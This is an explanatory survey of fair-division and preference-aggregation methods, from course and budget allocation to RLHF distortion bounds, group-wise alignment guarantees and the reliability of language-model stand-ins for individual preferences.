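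This guarantee is ex ante, meaning it covers people's chances before the draw, and almost everyone in the pool ends up without a seat. That seems acceptable here, since losing the draw leaves people no worse off than before. The guarantee also covers only volunteers, so people who never received an invitation have no guaranteed minimum chance of a seat.

David Kurokawa, Procaccia and Shah had used leximin in 2015 to design a lottery for unused classrooms, working with a large California school district. Districts in the state must share their facilities fairly with charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run. Each charter school reports how many classrooms it needs and which sites would suit it, and the lottery maximizes the lowest chance any school has of getting a suitable site.

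With *n* schools, any school whose needs some site could meet has at least a 1/*n* chance of having them met, because the district could always pick a school at random and serve it first. The researchers proved that the lottery is also envy-free and that schools can't gain by misreporting, even as a group. In their experiments, it ran quickly on cases of realistic size. It's unclear how much the district came to rely on it.

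### City budgets

In participatory budgeting, residents vote on how a city should spend part of its budget, and the result binds everyone. Cities usually fund the projects with the most votes until the money runs out. This method can leave a large minority with nothing, much like majority voting on Kemi's six settings.

The *method of equal shares*, which Dominik Peters and Piotr Skowron introduced in 2020, gives each voter control over an equal part of the budget. Voters approve projects or give them points, and the supporters of a winning project pay for it together from their parts. The method picks the projects that cost each supporter least for the benefit they bring, and stops when the supporters of any remaining project can't afford it. Wieliczka in Poland and Aarau in Switzerland used it in 2023.

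Suppose a city has 100 voters and 100,000 to spend, and every project costs 10,000. Sixty voters live in the north and approve ten projects there, while 40 live in the south and approve ten others. If the city funds the projects with the most votes, all ten will be in the north. Under equal shares, each voter controls 1,000, so the northern voters get six projects and the southern voters get four.

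Like the group rights in the proportional veto core, this guarantee depends on a group's members agreeing on what they want. A voter who supports only projects that nobody else likes has just 1,000 to spend, which is too little to fund any of them. Equal shares therefore gives everyone an equal budget but does not guarantee each person a minimum outcome. Money can also be left over when no remaining project's supporters can afford it, and a city then needs an extra rule for spending the remainder.

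### Models that vote for people

412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity, collects surplus food and must quickly decide which organization receives each donation. Holding a vote every time would be impractical. Procaccia calls the solution *virtual democracy*. People first state their preferences in example cases, and a computer learns a model of each person's preferences. When a new donation arrives, the models predict how each person would rank the possible recipients, and a voting rule combines the predictions.

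The voters included donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organizations. They compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in features such as distance, local poverty and the time since the last donation. The voting rule was the Borda count, which standard RLHF approximates. It produced a ranked list for the charity's staff, who still made the decision.

Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, who developed the tool with the charity, reported in 2019 that participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs. They also found that the tool improved how donations were distributed. It is unclear how much the charity uses the tool today.

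Each participant votes on where the food goes, but nobody is guaranteed a minimum amount. A recipient could rank low for every donation and get nothing, even with the method working as intended. The votes also express opinions about who *should* get food, which may differ from what each recipient wants for itself. Guaranteeing recipients a minimum would require a separate rule, and such guarantees are very hard to make when goods arrive one at a time.

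### Asking a language model what is fair

A language model could replace all of these procedures with a conversation in which people describe what they want in their own words and the model proposes a division. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies which found that models do at least as well as people at finding envy-free divisions, and that models given everyone's values put more weight than people do on total value and Pareto optimality.

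The researchers' own audit examined how models judge a division from the position of someone who receives a share. It used an existing dataset in which 150 people each judged whether their share was acceptable in ten divisions of pirate treasure. Each division split ten items among four pirates. In one example, the treasure was worth 236 dollars to the participant and their share was worth 73 dollars, or 31 percent of the total, which is more than the proportional share of 25 percent.

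The researchers asked the models the same questions in the same order. The seven models in the main comparison gave the same individual answers as their human counterparts 55 to 67 percent of the time. Larger models that reason at length did no better than small ones. Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, matched people best, while the most recent model, GPT-5.6-Terra, matched 61 percent of the answers. Models agreed with people most when a share was very small or very large, which is also when people agreed most with one another.

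Most models accepted a smaller percentage of shares than people did. The table gives the percentages for people and three of the models. The first two columns include only shares that met a proportional or maximin benchmark, or came within one item of the proportional share.

| | Sees only own share | Sees every share | Asked whether the share is acceptable | Asked whether to keep it or swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
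| People | 80 | 86 | 73 | 31 |
| Phi-4 | 36 | 69 | 63 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33 | 14 | 25 | 46 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 33 | 19 | 30 | 26 |

When all the shares were visible, models usually accepted envy-free divisions, and the advanced reasoning models almost never accepted anything weaker. People accepted shares that met only a weaker standard, such as the maximin share, about half the time. Envy-free divisions of indivisible goods often don't exist, so a strict model negotiating for someone might turn down a share that she would gladly have taken.

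The standard the models used also changed with the question. For three of the models, Han and colleagues used another model to identify the standard in the reasoning behind each answer. When the models were shown only their own share, their answers mostly relied on whether it reached a quarter of the total. When they were shown every share and had to decide whether to swap, their answers mostly relied on their own gain, unless the division was envy-free. When they were also shown everyone's values and had to say whether their share was acceptable, their answers mostly relied on whether there was envy.

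Spliddit's designers chose a fairness guarantee and then an algorithm that satisfies it. A language model that judges fairness directly has no fixed guarantee, and whoever writes the prompt may change the standard without meaning to.

Every model also took swaps that would benefit both sides in more than 80 percent of cases, whereas people did so less than half the time. But some people gave up value to help another pirate, which most models never did.

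Training the models on people's answers didn't fix the mismatch. Phi-4 improved on some questions, but mainly by repeating the most common human answer. Another small model, Gemma-3, became more than 40 percent less accurate on questions about swapping. The researchers think there is too little data available for this kind of training. The participants were mostly from the United States and Canada, and their answers about a pirate story may be a poor guide to how people judge a share of housing or medical care.

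A language model could turn people's descriptions into numbers, let them correct those numbers, and pass the results to an algorithm with a known guarantee. The guarantee would then depend on how accurate the numbers were, but not on how someone had phrased the question.

### What the working cases share

Spliddit, Course Match, the assembly lotteries and equal shares all start with a fixed list of people. The number of people, *n*, is needed to calculate a 1/*n* share or to know how many bundles a maximin share requires. These systems also divide a limited set of things (rooms, seats or a sum of money), so a computer can search for an outcome that meets the guarantee. People supply the relevant information themselves, usually as points, ratings or votes, so they can compare the result with what they asked for.

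Computing clusters meet these conditions more loosely. Teams and tasks come and go, but the scheduler can correct an imbalance within minutes as tasks finish.

Unlike the other systems, the food-rescue tool allocates donations as they arrive, without knowing how many recipients or loads will follow, and uses learned models in place of human voters. Its design is the closest of these systems to a language model trained on human feedback, and it does not guarantee anyone a minimum outcome.

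## What can be guaranteed from rankings and comparisons alone

Spliddit's users divide points among the goods, which shows how much more they value one good than another. Many systems have less information. A housing office may have only each applicant's ranking of the flats, and the developer of a language model usually has only people's choices between pairs of responses. This limits what a system can guarantee, even with plenty of data and honest answers.

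### Six goods that everyone ranks alike

Suppose three people are dividing six goods and all rank the goods in the same order. *On Truthful Mechanisms for Maximin Share Allocations* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and Markakis, 2016) proves that a system with only the rankings can't guarantee everyone more than half of their maximin share. If the system knew how much each person valued the goods, it could always give everyone at least 11/12 of that share.

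Any of the three people might value only the top three goods. Her maximin share would then be one of those goods, and without one she would have nothing she values. The system therefore has to give each person one of the top three goods. It also has to allow for the following possibilities, which all fit the same ranking.

| Person whose best good is | She might value | Her maximin share | Goods she needs for more than half |
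|---|---|---|---|
| The top good | All six equally | Two goods | 2 |
| The second good | The top good highly and the other five equally | Two of the five | 2 |
| The third good | The top two highly and the other four equally | All of the four | 3 |

That makes seven goods, but there are only six. For three people, the limit of one half is exact, because the system can reach it by letting them pick in the order 1, 2, 3, 3, repeated.

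The argument extends to *n* people and a very large number of goods. A person whose best good is at position *i* might value the *i* − 1 goods above it highly and all the others equally. The valuable goods fill *i* − 1 of her bundles, so her maximin share is about 1/(*n* − *i* + 1) of the others. A system that promises everyone a fraction α of their share has to give her α/(*n* − *i* + 1) of the goods. Adding this up over all *n* people gives

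α × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*) = α × *H*ₙ

which can't be more than 1. So no method based on rankings of single goods can guarantee more than 1/*H*ₙ of the maximin share.

*Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanisms for MMS Approximation* (Babaioff, Feige and Manaker Morag, 2026) comes close to this limit with a lottery that guarantees everyone 1/(*H*ₙ₋₁ + 2) of their maximin share in every outcome, and their proportional share on average.

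| People | Limit with rankings alone | Guarantee of the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34% | 21% |
| 100 | 19% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 13% | 11% |
| 1,000,000 | 7% | 6% |

With full values, the guarantee is 7/9, or 78 percent, for any number of people.

### Picking orders and short lists

*Fair and Efficient Resource Allocation with Partial Information* (Halpern and Shah, 2021) gives an earlier method that guarantees 1/(2*H*ₙ) with a fixed picking order. Everyone picks once, and then those who waited longest pick most often. With ten people, the last to pick gets about one in every six later turns, while the first needs only about one in 59. The last picker needs more goods because the others may have taken her nine favorites, each of which could have filled a bundle on its own.

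People often rank only their favorites, which weakens the guarantee further. With ten people and 100 goods, Halpern and Shah's method guarantees 17 percent of the maximin share from complete rankings and 8 percent if everyone ranks their top 50. If everyone ranks nine goods, the best possible guarantee is 1/46, or about 2 percent. If everyone ranks only eight, no positive fraction can be guaranteed, because everyone might list the same eight goods. At least two people would then get none of them, and the system would have no information about which of the other 92 goods those two want.

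Rankings are an even worse guide to total welfare. Halpern and Shah rescale each person's values to add up to 1 and prove that a system given only rankings, even complete ones, can't guarantee more than 1/*n* of the highest possible total. A system with no information could guarantee the same share by giving everything to one person.

Some other guarantees need only rankings. If people take turns picking goods, the result is always envy-free up to one good. Rankings also work better for chores than for goods. Lin and colleagues cite a ranking-based method that never gives anyone more than 5/3 of their maximin share of the chores.

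For goods, one extra number per person allows a much stronger guarantee. Babaioff and colleagues count how many of each person's *n* favorite goods are worth less than a certain fraction of her maximin share. If the system knows this number for everyone, it can guarantee each person a quarter of her share, however many people there are. The guarantee does not ensure that people report the number honestly.

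### Comparing whole bundles

In the example with six goods, her ranking doesn't show whether the top good is worth more to her than the other five together or about the same as one of them. The system could find out by asking whether she would rather have the top good or the other five. Her answer is only a comparison, but it shows something about how much she values the goods.

Bu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods with Comparison-Based Queries*, study systems that may ask only questions of this kind. Their algorithm guarantees everyone half of their maximin share. With four or more people, this is above the limit for rankings of single goods. For a fixed number of people, the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the number of goods. A simple search shows how so few can be enough. To cut a row of 1,000 goods into two parts that someone values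 as equally as possible, the system asks which side of the middle she prefers, moves the cut toward that side, and repeats. Each answer halves the number of places where the cut could go, so about ten questions are enough.

In November 2026, Lin and colleagues showed that bundle comparisons remove the limit almost completely in very large populations. Their algorithm for giving everyone at least 1 − ε of a full maximin share doesn't need numerical values. With *n* people and *m* goods, the number of comparisons it needs is at most a constant times

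*n*² × (log *m*)/ε + *n*⁸/ε⁶

The number of questions grows very quickly with the number of people and hardly at all with the number of goods. For 1,000 people and a shortfall of 10 percent, the second term is already 10³⁰, and the proof requires far more than 1,000 people. The result proves that bundle comparisons contain enough information for nearly full shares, but nobody could answer that many questions. For populations of ordinary size, Bu and colleagues' guarantee of one half is more useful.

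### When choices don't show average utility

The developer of a language model can't divide responses into bundles, and each annotator may compare only a few pairs. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask whether these comparisons are enough even for high average utility. They measure a method by its *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any model could achieve to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, the method achieves half the highest possible average utility.

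They assume that each person has her own utility for every response, between 0 and 1, and that her choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with β times her utilities in place of the scores. The number β measures how reliably choices follow utility, and it is the same for everyone. If each person makes one comparison and there are many possible responses, the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee is

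(β/2) × (*e*^β + 1)/(*e*^β − 1)

This holds even with an unlimited number of people.

| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Chance of choosing one worth 0.6 over one worth 0.5 | Lowest distortion | Guaranteed share of the highest average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 52% | 1.08 | 92% |
| 4 | 98% | 60% | 2.07 | 48% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 73% | 5.00 | 20% |

The guarantee gets worse as people choose more reliably. At β = 1, people often pick the response they like less, but how often they do so is a good indication of how strongly they prefer the other one. At β = 10, someone who prefers a response by 0.4 picks it 98 percent of the time, so her choices look almost the same as those of someone who prefers it by 1.

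Suppose β is 4, and 17 percent of users get a utility of 1 from response A and 0 from every other response. The remaining 83 percent get 0 from A and 0.1 from every other response. The first group picks A over another response 98 percent of the time and the second group does so 40 percent of the time, so A wins half of its comparisons overall. The other responses also tie with one another, so the data would look the same if any of them were in A's place. With many responses, a system is unlikely to find A by guessing. A's average utility is 0.17, about twice the 0.083 average for each of the others.

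The minority's preference for A is ten times as strong as the majority's preference against it. But the minority's choice probability is only about five times as far from one half, because a probability can't go above 100 percent. Strong preferences therefore count for less than they should.

Asking each person more questions could help if the system records who gave which answers. In the example, the same people would keep choosing A. With enough repeated comparisons from each person, a system could estimate everyone's utilities up to a constant and find the best response. But Gölz and colleagues prove that standard RLHF, like any other method that rarely chooses a response that loses to every rival, faces the same limit however many comparisons each person makes.

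### How close training methods come

*Nash learning from human feedback* (NLHF) achieves the lowest possible distortion. It searches for a mixture of responses that no other mixture beats in more than half of comparisons. Gölz and colleagues prove that this guarantee holds however people's utilities vary and however the developer chooses the pairs to compare. It also holds when the model must stay close to the original, provided that the benchmark is held to the same limit.

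RLHF can have higher distortion than the lowest possible value. If there is no limit on how far the model can move from the original, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of that value. This upper bound is 4.3 at β = 4 and 25 at β = 10. For large β, RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about β, or twice the lowest possible value. Leaderboards that rank language models by people's choices between pairs of answers have the same problem, because they use the same formula. The top model may give people much lower average utility than one further down.

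If RLHF has to keep the model close to the original, its distortion can grow exponentially with β. In Gölz and colleagues' example, most comparisons involve a popular response that the original model almost never gives. Two other responses usually lose to it. One is worth a little to nearly everybody, but the other wins slightly more often because a tiny minority loves it, so RLHF gives the minority's favorite the higher score of the two. RLHF can't move the model far enough to give the popular response, so the model gives the minority's favorite nearly all the time.

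That example depends on annotators comparing responses that the original model rarely gives. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues find in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that RLHF avoids exponential distortion if the developer caps the scores before training on them. With this cap, distortion grows only in proportion to β, as it does for NLHF, when both responses in every pair come from the original model. So ordinary RLHF may raise average utility reasonably well if the developer collects the comparisons carefully.

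Low distortion does not protect individuals, however. In the example with β = 4, always giving A produces the highest average utility but leaves 83 percent of users with nothing.

### Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback

The limit on distortion assumes that everyone gets the same mixture of responses. If the system knows something about each user, such as her age or saved settings, it can give different users different mixtures. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, October 2026) introduced Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), which uses such information to protect several groups at once.

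This would be easy if the groups didn't overlap, because the developer could run NLHF separately for each. But a user who is both a parent and a coffee expert can get only one mixture. With 20 groups, training one for every combination could require more than a million mixtures, most with hardly any data.

GLHF instead keeps one mixture and one weight for each group. At the start, every group has the original model's mixture, and all groups have equal weights. When a user arrives, the algorithm blends the mixtures of all the groups she belongs to, giving more influence to groups with larger weights. It draws one response from the blend and another at random from the rest. The user then makes a single comparison, picking the response she prefers.

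If the blend includes the winner with probability *p* and the loser with probability *q*, the algorithm then gives the winner *q*/(*p* + *q*) points and the loser −*p*/(*p* + *q*). An unexpected win therefore earns more points than an expected one. Suppose the user belongs to two groups with equal influence and picks B over A.

| | Response A | Response B | Response C | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
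| Parents' mixture | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.1 |
| Coffee experts' mixture | 70% | 10% | 20% | −0.1 |
| Blend | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0 |

B gets 0.75 points and A gets −0.25. The parents' mixture did better than the blend, so its weight rises and the experts' weight falls. The algorithm also shifts both groups' mixtures toward B and leaves the groups she doesn't belong to unchanged. After the last comparison, it averages all the versions of its policy, and new users get the resulting mixture for their combination of groups.

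The blend always scores zero on these points. If one group's mixture kept doing better than the blend among that group's members, its weight would keep rising until it dominated the blend. Each group's mixture also moves toward whatever its members prefer. So with enough data, no single fixed mixture can do much better among a group's members than what they already get.

As the data grow, every group's average utility therefore reaches, at once, at least the fraction in the earlier table (48 percent at β = 4) of what the best fixed mixture for that group would achieve. The guarantee is stronger for groups whose members agree. If nearly all members have the same favorite and the model is free to give it, distortion approaches 1. Unlike the minimum that Latham and Moharrami set for a protected group, this guarantee doesn't require the developer to choose a level in advance.

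The data required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but can still be large. With four responses, six groups and the same limit on the mixtures as in the coffee test below, the formula gives about 190,000 comparisons from a group's members. With that many, the developer can be 95 percent sure that no fixed mixture would win more than 55 percent of comparisons against what the group gets.

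### A test with four coffees

Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They treated everyone as one group and defined five others by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. They trained the algorithm on one simulated choice from each person in the training set and measured the results with other people's ratings. No mixture could include any one coffee more than about 73 percent of the time.

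| Method | Average distortion for the worst-served group | Share of the group's best fixed mixture |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 93% |
| The same algorithm with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 80% |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 78% |
| A coffee chosen at random | 1.12 | 89% |

GLHF did clearly better than NLHF for the worst-served group, but only slightly better than choosing a coffee at random. NLHF raised average utility across the population but left several groups worse off than a random choice would have.

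In this test, the simulated people always chose the coffee they had rated higher. This corresponds to the limit as β grows, where the theory guarantees nothing, so GLHF did much better than its guarantee. The result was similar with β = 4, at 1.09 for GLHF and 1.27 for NLHF. However, the researchers had seen some of the data before they chose the groups, and they picked some groups because their tastes differed from the average. The advantage could be smaller for groups that are less predictive of people's tastes.

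In a second test, a language model played 16 personas and rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. Distortion for the worst-served group was 1.07 with GLHF, 1.36 with NLHF and 1.74 with choosing an answer at random. Random choice did badly partly because two of the six answers were wrong.

### Members whom the average hides

GLHF's guarantee covers a group's average, so, like a group floor, it can leave an individual member badly off. If nine of a group's ten members want only response A and the tenth, Tariq, wants only B, then always giving A is the best fixed mixture for the group and has a distortion of 1, even though Tariq gets nothing. GLHF can help him only if he also belongs to another group that likes B.

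Overlapping groups can also make a policy look better than it is. Brodkey and colleagues describe a case with three equally common kinds of user who all get 1 from A and nothing from B. One group contains the first and second kinds, and the other contains the second and third. If only the second kind gets A, each group averages one half, even though two thirds of users get nothing. A promise that each group gets at least half of its best average would allow this policy, but GLHF's stronger guarantee for people who agree would rule it out.

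In principle, the developer could make every person a group of one. The guarantee would then cover each person's own utility, but its accuracy would depend on how many comparisons that person had made. The example with four responses and six groups needed about 190,000 comparisons from each group for a single prompt, and more groups would raise that number slightly.

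## When inferred preferences are wrong

Most systems have only a few answers from each person, so they must estimate the rest of that person's preferences. A guarantee computed from those estimates applies to the estimated preferences, and how good the outcome is for the actual person depends on how wrong the estimates are and in which direction.

### From errors in values to a weaker promise

Suppose a system's estimate of what each good is worth to Dana always lies between 1 − δ and 1 + δ times the true value. With additive valuations, the same limits hold for every bundle. In the division that gives Dana her true maximin share, each bundle is worth at least 1 − δ times that share by the system's estimates. Her estimated share therefore can't be lower than that. The system gives her a bundle that it values at α times the estimated share or more, and the bundle's true value is at least the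 estimated value divided by 1 + δ. So Dana gets at least

α × (1 − δ)/(1 + δ)

of her true maximin share.

| Largest error in any value | What remains of a 7/9 guarantee | Fraction of the estimated share needed to secure half of the true one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 20% | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 30% | 0.42 | 0.93 |
| 50% | 0.26 | Impossible by this method |

The last column shows the margin a designer has to add. With errors of up to 20 percent, the system can still guarantee everyone half of their true share. This requires giving each person three quarters of their estimated share, which is just below the 7/9 that known algorithms can guarantee. With errors of 30 percent, no known algorithm can always deliver the required fraction.

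An error that changes the value of every good by the same proportion does no harm. If the system undervalues everything by a fifth, Dana's estimated share also falls by a fifth, and she still gets the full promised fraction. She can lose out when the system overvalues what she receives and undervalues the rest. Suppose Dana values six goods at 10, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 2, so her maximin share among three people is 7. The system records the good worth 4 as 5 and undervalues each of the others by a quarter. Her estimated share is then 6, so the system may give her only the good recorded as 5, which it calculates as 83 percent of her share. She values that good at 4, which is 57 percent of her real share.

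### Who falls below an estimated floor

Few systems can put a firm limit on every error. More often they have a standard error, which describes how far off an estimate typically is. If estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, a system that holds a person exactly at her estimated floor leaves her below her real floor about half the time.

A system that maximizes total welfare subject to floors is designed to take as much as it can from people whose wishes conflict with everyone else's, stopping only when they reach the floor. Average welfare can still match the estimates exactly, because people who do better than expected offset those who do worse.

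Aiming above a person's welfare floor reduces the risk that an estimation error leaves her below it. If the errors follow a bell curve, she falls below the floor 16 percent of the time when her estimated welfare is one standard error above it, and 5 percent of the time when it is 1.64 standard errors above.

Having 95 percent confidence for each person can leave 50,000 of a million people unprotected. To be 95 percent sure that nobody falls below the floor, a designer can limit each person's chance of falling below it to one in 20 million, because these chances add up to at most 5 percent across a million people. This widens the margin to about 5.3 standard errors. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of answers, so keeping the margin as narrow as before takes about ten times as many answers from each person. The calculation also assumes that errors still follow a bell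 curve very far from its center, which is risky when the system has misunderstood someone.

A 95 percent success rate across the whole population is a weaker guarantee than a 95 percent success rate for each person, because a system can achieve the population-wide rate while failing every member of a minority that makes up 5 percent of the population.

### Floors that hold for every plausible preference

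*Robust optimization* builds the margin into the choice of outcome. The system keeps a range of plausible preferences for each person and chooses an outcome that meets her floor under all of them. Harm-bounded alignment could use this method, since Wojtowicz and colleagues take reported preferences as given and leave aside how to estimate them.

In the earlier example of that method, the weights on detail and humor were 3 and 1 for Lena, 1 and 2 for Omar, and −2 and 1 for Petra. A floor of zero meant that nobody did worse than under a coin flip. Now suppose that each weight could be wrong by up to *r* in either direction. If ψ₁ and ψ₂ are the model's impacts on detail and humor, a person with estimated weights θ₁ and θ₂ is safe if

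θ₁ψ₁ + θ₂ψ₂ − *r*(|ψ₁| + |ψ₂|) ≥ 0

The best model that is safe for all three people changes as follows.

| Possible error *r* | Impact on detail | Impact on humor | Total estimated welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 5 |
| 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 4.67 |
| 1/2 | 1/5 | 1 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| More than 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The protection reduces the gains only slightly at first, but eliminates them once *r* exceeds 1. The system then can't rule out that Lena or Petra dislikes humor, and no change in detail would compensate them both. Only a coin flip on every question is certain to be safe. Better information about Lena and Petra would restore the gains, but learning more about Omar would hardly help.

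### How accurately students report what they want

Course Match, the system that assigns Wharton's students to courses, relies on ratings that students enter themselves. Before the school adopted it, Budish and Kessler tested it in a laboratory with students' real preferences (*Can Market Participants Report Their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?*, 2022). They checked the ratings by asking students to choose between pairs of schedules.

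*Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation* (Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues, 2022) reports that students used little of what the system let them express. On average, they rated only half of the 25 courses and adjusted the value of only about one of the 300 possible pairs of courses. The median student adjusted none. About 16 percent of students would have preferred another schedule, and the median difference in utility was 13 percent.

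Budish and Kessler concluded that students reported their preferences accurately enough for the system to deliver its main benefits. 42 percent of students preferred their schedule from Course Match, and 32 percent preferred the one from the auction Wharton was using. This supports the school's decision to switch, but it doesn't show how much the reporting mistakes hurt the student who fared worst.

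Soumalias and colleagues estimated that loss by simulating 100 students who chose among 25 courses and made mistakes like those in the experiment. They repeated this 500 times. They also tested a remedy. After a student enters her ratings, a small neural network learns to predict her utility for any schedule. The software then asks her which of two schedules she prefers and retrains the network after each answer, in less than a second.

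In the table, 100 is the average utility that students would get if the system knew their preferences fully.

| What the system knows | Average student | Worst-off student |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings without mistakes | 98.8 | 72.7 |
| Ratings with typical mistakes | 79.3 | 41.5 |
| The same, plus 10 random comparisons | 79.9 | 42.2 |
| The same, plus 10 comparisons with her best schedule so far | 86.7 | 46.3 |
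| The same, plus 10 comparisons chosen by the new method | 87.6 | 52.2 |
| The same, plus 20 comparisons chosen by the new method | 90.2 | 55.1 |

Because of the mistakes, the average student loses about 20 points and the worst-off student loses 31. Asking ten well-chosen questions recovers 43 percent of the average loss and 34 percent of the worst-off student's loss.

The choice of questions matters most for the worst-off students. The new method keeps a ranked list of schedules and finds the place of each new one by repeatedly halving the list, so one answer can settle several comparisons the student was never asked to make. Comparing each new schedule only with the student's best so far raises the average nearly as much as the new method does, but raises the minimum less than half as much.

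The simulation assumes that students answer the comparisons correctly, though the gains stayed high when many answers were wrong. Extra information doesn't help everyone. When one student answered ten questions and nobody else answered any, she preferred her new schedule 78.5 percent of the time and her old one 10.4 percent. The questions are optional, and a student who skips them still depends on her first ratings.

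### Answers that change from one day to the next

Asking more questions helps only if a person has a settled preference to discover. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. In the larger of two studies, participants faced 60 such choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the choices appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a new order.

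On three easy cases, the 52 participants with enough data gave the same answer more than 99 percent of the time. On controversial cases, participants across the two studies departed from their usual answer 10 to 18 percent of the time. Only five of the 52 were consistent on all six.

The inconsistent answers don't seem to come from carelessness. Participants took longer over answers that broke with their usual choice, and they changed their minds most when the weights they seemed to give each factor put the two patients at nearly equal priority. This instability is less alarming for a floor, because someone who is almost indifferent loses little from either answer.

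The models fitted to people's answers are more of a concern because they can change between sessions. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions over all possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person agreed about 80 percent of the time, while models of two different people agreed 73 percent of the time. Some of the disagreement comes from having only 60 answers per session, but models trained on an artificial participant who always followed one rule agreed 89 percent of the time. A system that learns someone's preferences in one session may therefore protect preferences that differ noticeably from those the person expresses a week later.

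*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study with three to five sessions, found much the same. Its 404 participants changed their answers to repeated cases 6 to 20 percent of the time. Prediction errors were 5 to 16 percent higher for people with unstable answers and unstable models than for stable people, and the errors grew over time. Some participants had come to use fewer of the patients' features, while others' answers seemed to vary at random.

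These two kinds of change need different remedies. Averaging over several sessions removes random variation, but it is wrong for someone who has changed her mind on reflection. Choices alone often don't show which has happened. Keswani and colleagues therefore ask whether a system should follow the earlier preference, the later one, both or neither. The system must settle this before it can apply a floor, because the same outcome can be above the floor by Monday's preferences and below it by Friday's.

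### Language models as stand-ins for individuals

A developer who can't question everyone may ask a language model to predict how each person would answer. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough test of this approach, gave a model each participant's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. The participants and these "digital twins" then answered new questions in 19 studies measuring 164 outcomes.

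| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing (the model's own answer) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Fourteen demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Accuracy here is one minus the average error as a fraction of the answer scale. Adding the long personal record to the demographic facts barely improved it. The record did help tell people apart, as the higher correlation shows, but a floor also depends on how high or low each person's ratings are. If two people rate something 2 and 4 out of 7 and their twins answer 3 and 5, the twins have the order right but are each one point off.

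Earlier tests had much better results. In one that Peng and colleagues cite, twins built from two-hour interviews predicted people's survey answers 85 percent as accurately as their own repeated answers did. But many questions get similar answers from everyone, so a twin can score well without capturing anything personal. The test also found a high correlation, but across the questions each person answered rather than across people.

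Averages again hide who is served badly. The twins were more accurate for people with more education or higher incomes, and for those with moderate politics or moderate religious attendance. Their answers also varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes. That's a serious weakness in a guarantee meant for people with unusual preferences, because the errors make those preferences look more typical than they are.

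Most of these tests used GPT-4.1, but the gaps between groups persist in newer models. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (Huang and Lee, 2026) tested three models on predicting the answers of 340 Americans from six facts about each person, such as age, education and party. One question, answered on a five-point scale, was whether vaccines are safe.

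| Model | Average error for Democrats | Average error for Republicans | Share predicted to answer "neither agree nor disagree" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 1.62 | 5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.58 | 1.23 | 1% |

Of the respondents, 26 percent chose the neutral answer. A simple statistical model given the same six facts had smaller average errors in five of the six combinations of model and question. Changing the prompt improved individual predictions, but for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a more formal prompt improved agreement with individuals on one question while making the overall distribution of answers less realistic. A developer who checks only individual agreement or only the overall distribution could therefore make the other worse.

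The newest models predict groups well. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) measures a prediction by how many real members of a group would give an equally accurate estimate. Across twenty groups, Claude Fable 5.2's predictions were as accurate as estimates from 27 group members, or from 163 once the prompt included the survey's overall result. That accuracy could be very useful for guaranteeing a minimum average outcome for a group. But it is little evidence of what any one member prefers, and models are worse at predicting disagreement than averages. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), a model without special training ranked 22 questions by their average answer with a correlation of 0.71, but by how much people's answers varied with a correlation of only 0.31.

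Reward models trained for individual users also have this problem. *PAFO* (2026) reports that the rarer a user's preferences are in the training data, the less accurately these models predict her choices. Giving more weight to users with rare preferences tends to move the error to the majority instead of reducing it, so *PAFO* trains separate reward models for groups of users with common and uncommon preferences.

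### Choosing whom to ask

If a developer can afford human answers for only a fifth of all comparisons, the remaining labels have to come from a model's predictions. *Who Should We Listen to More?* offers a way to decide whose answers to buy. It compares the predictions of a small model with those of several larger ones and estimates the small model's error on each comparison. If the small model gives a 90 percent chance that someone prefers the first response and the larger models average 20 percent, the expected squared error is

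0.2 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.8 × 0.9² = 0.65

If the larger models also say 90 percent, it is only 0.09. The value of asking about a comparison is then roughly

(*s*/*M*) × *w* × (*U* + ε)^(ρ − 1)

Here *s* is the expected error, *M* is the number of comparisons per person, *w* is a priority the developer assigns to the person, and *U* measures how accurate her labels already are, from 0 to 1. The constant ε is 0.5 in the experiments. With ρ = 1, her current accuracy makes no difference. With ρ = −5, an improvement for someone at 0.77 counts about 1.6 times as much as one for someone at 0.87. Choosing the most valuable question at each step provably maximizes the estimated total for a given number of questions.

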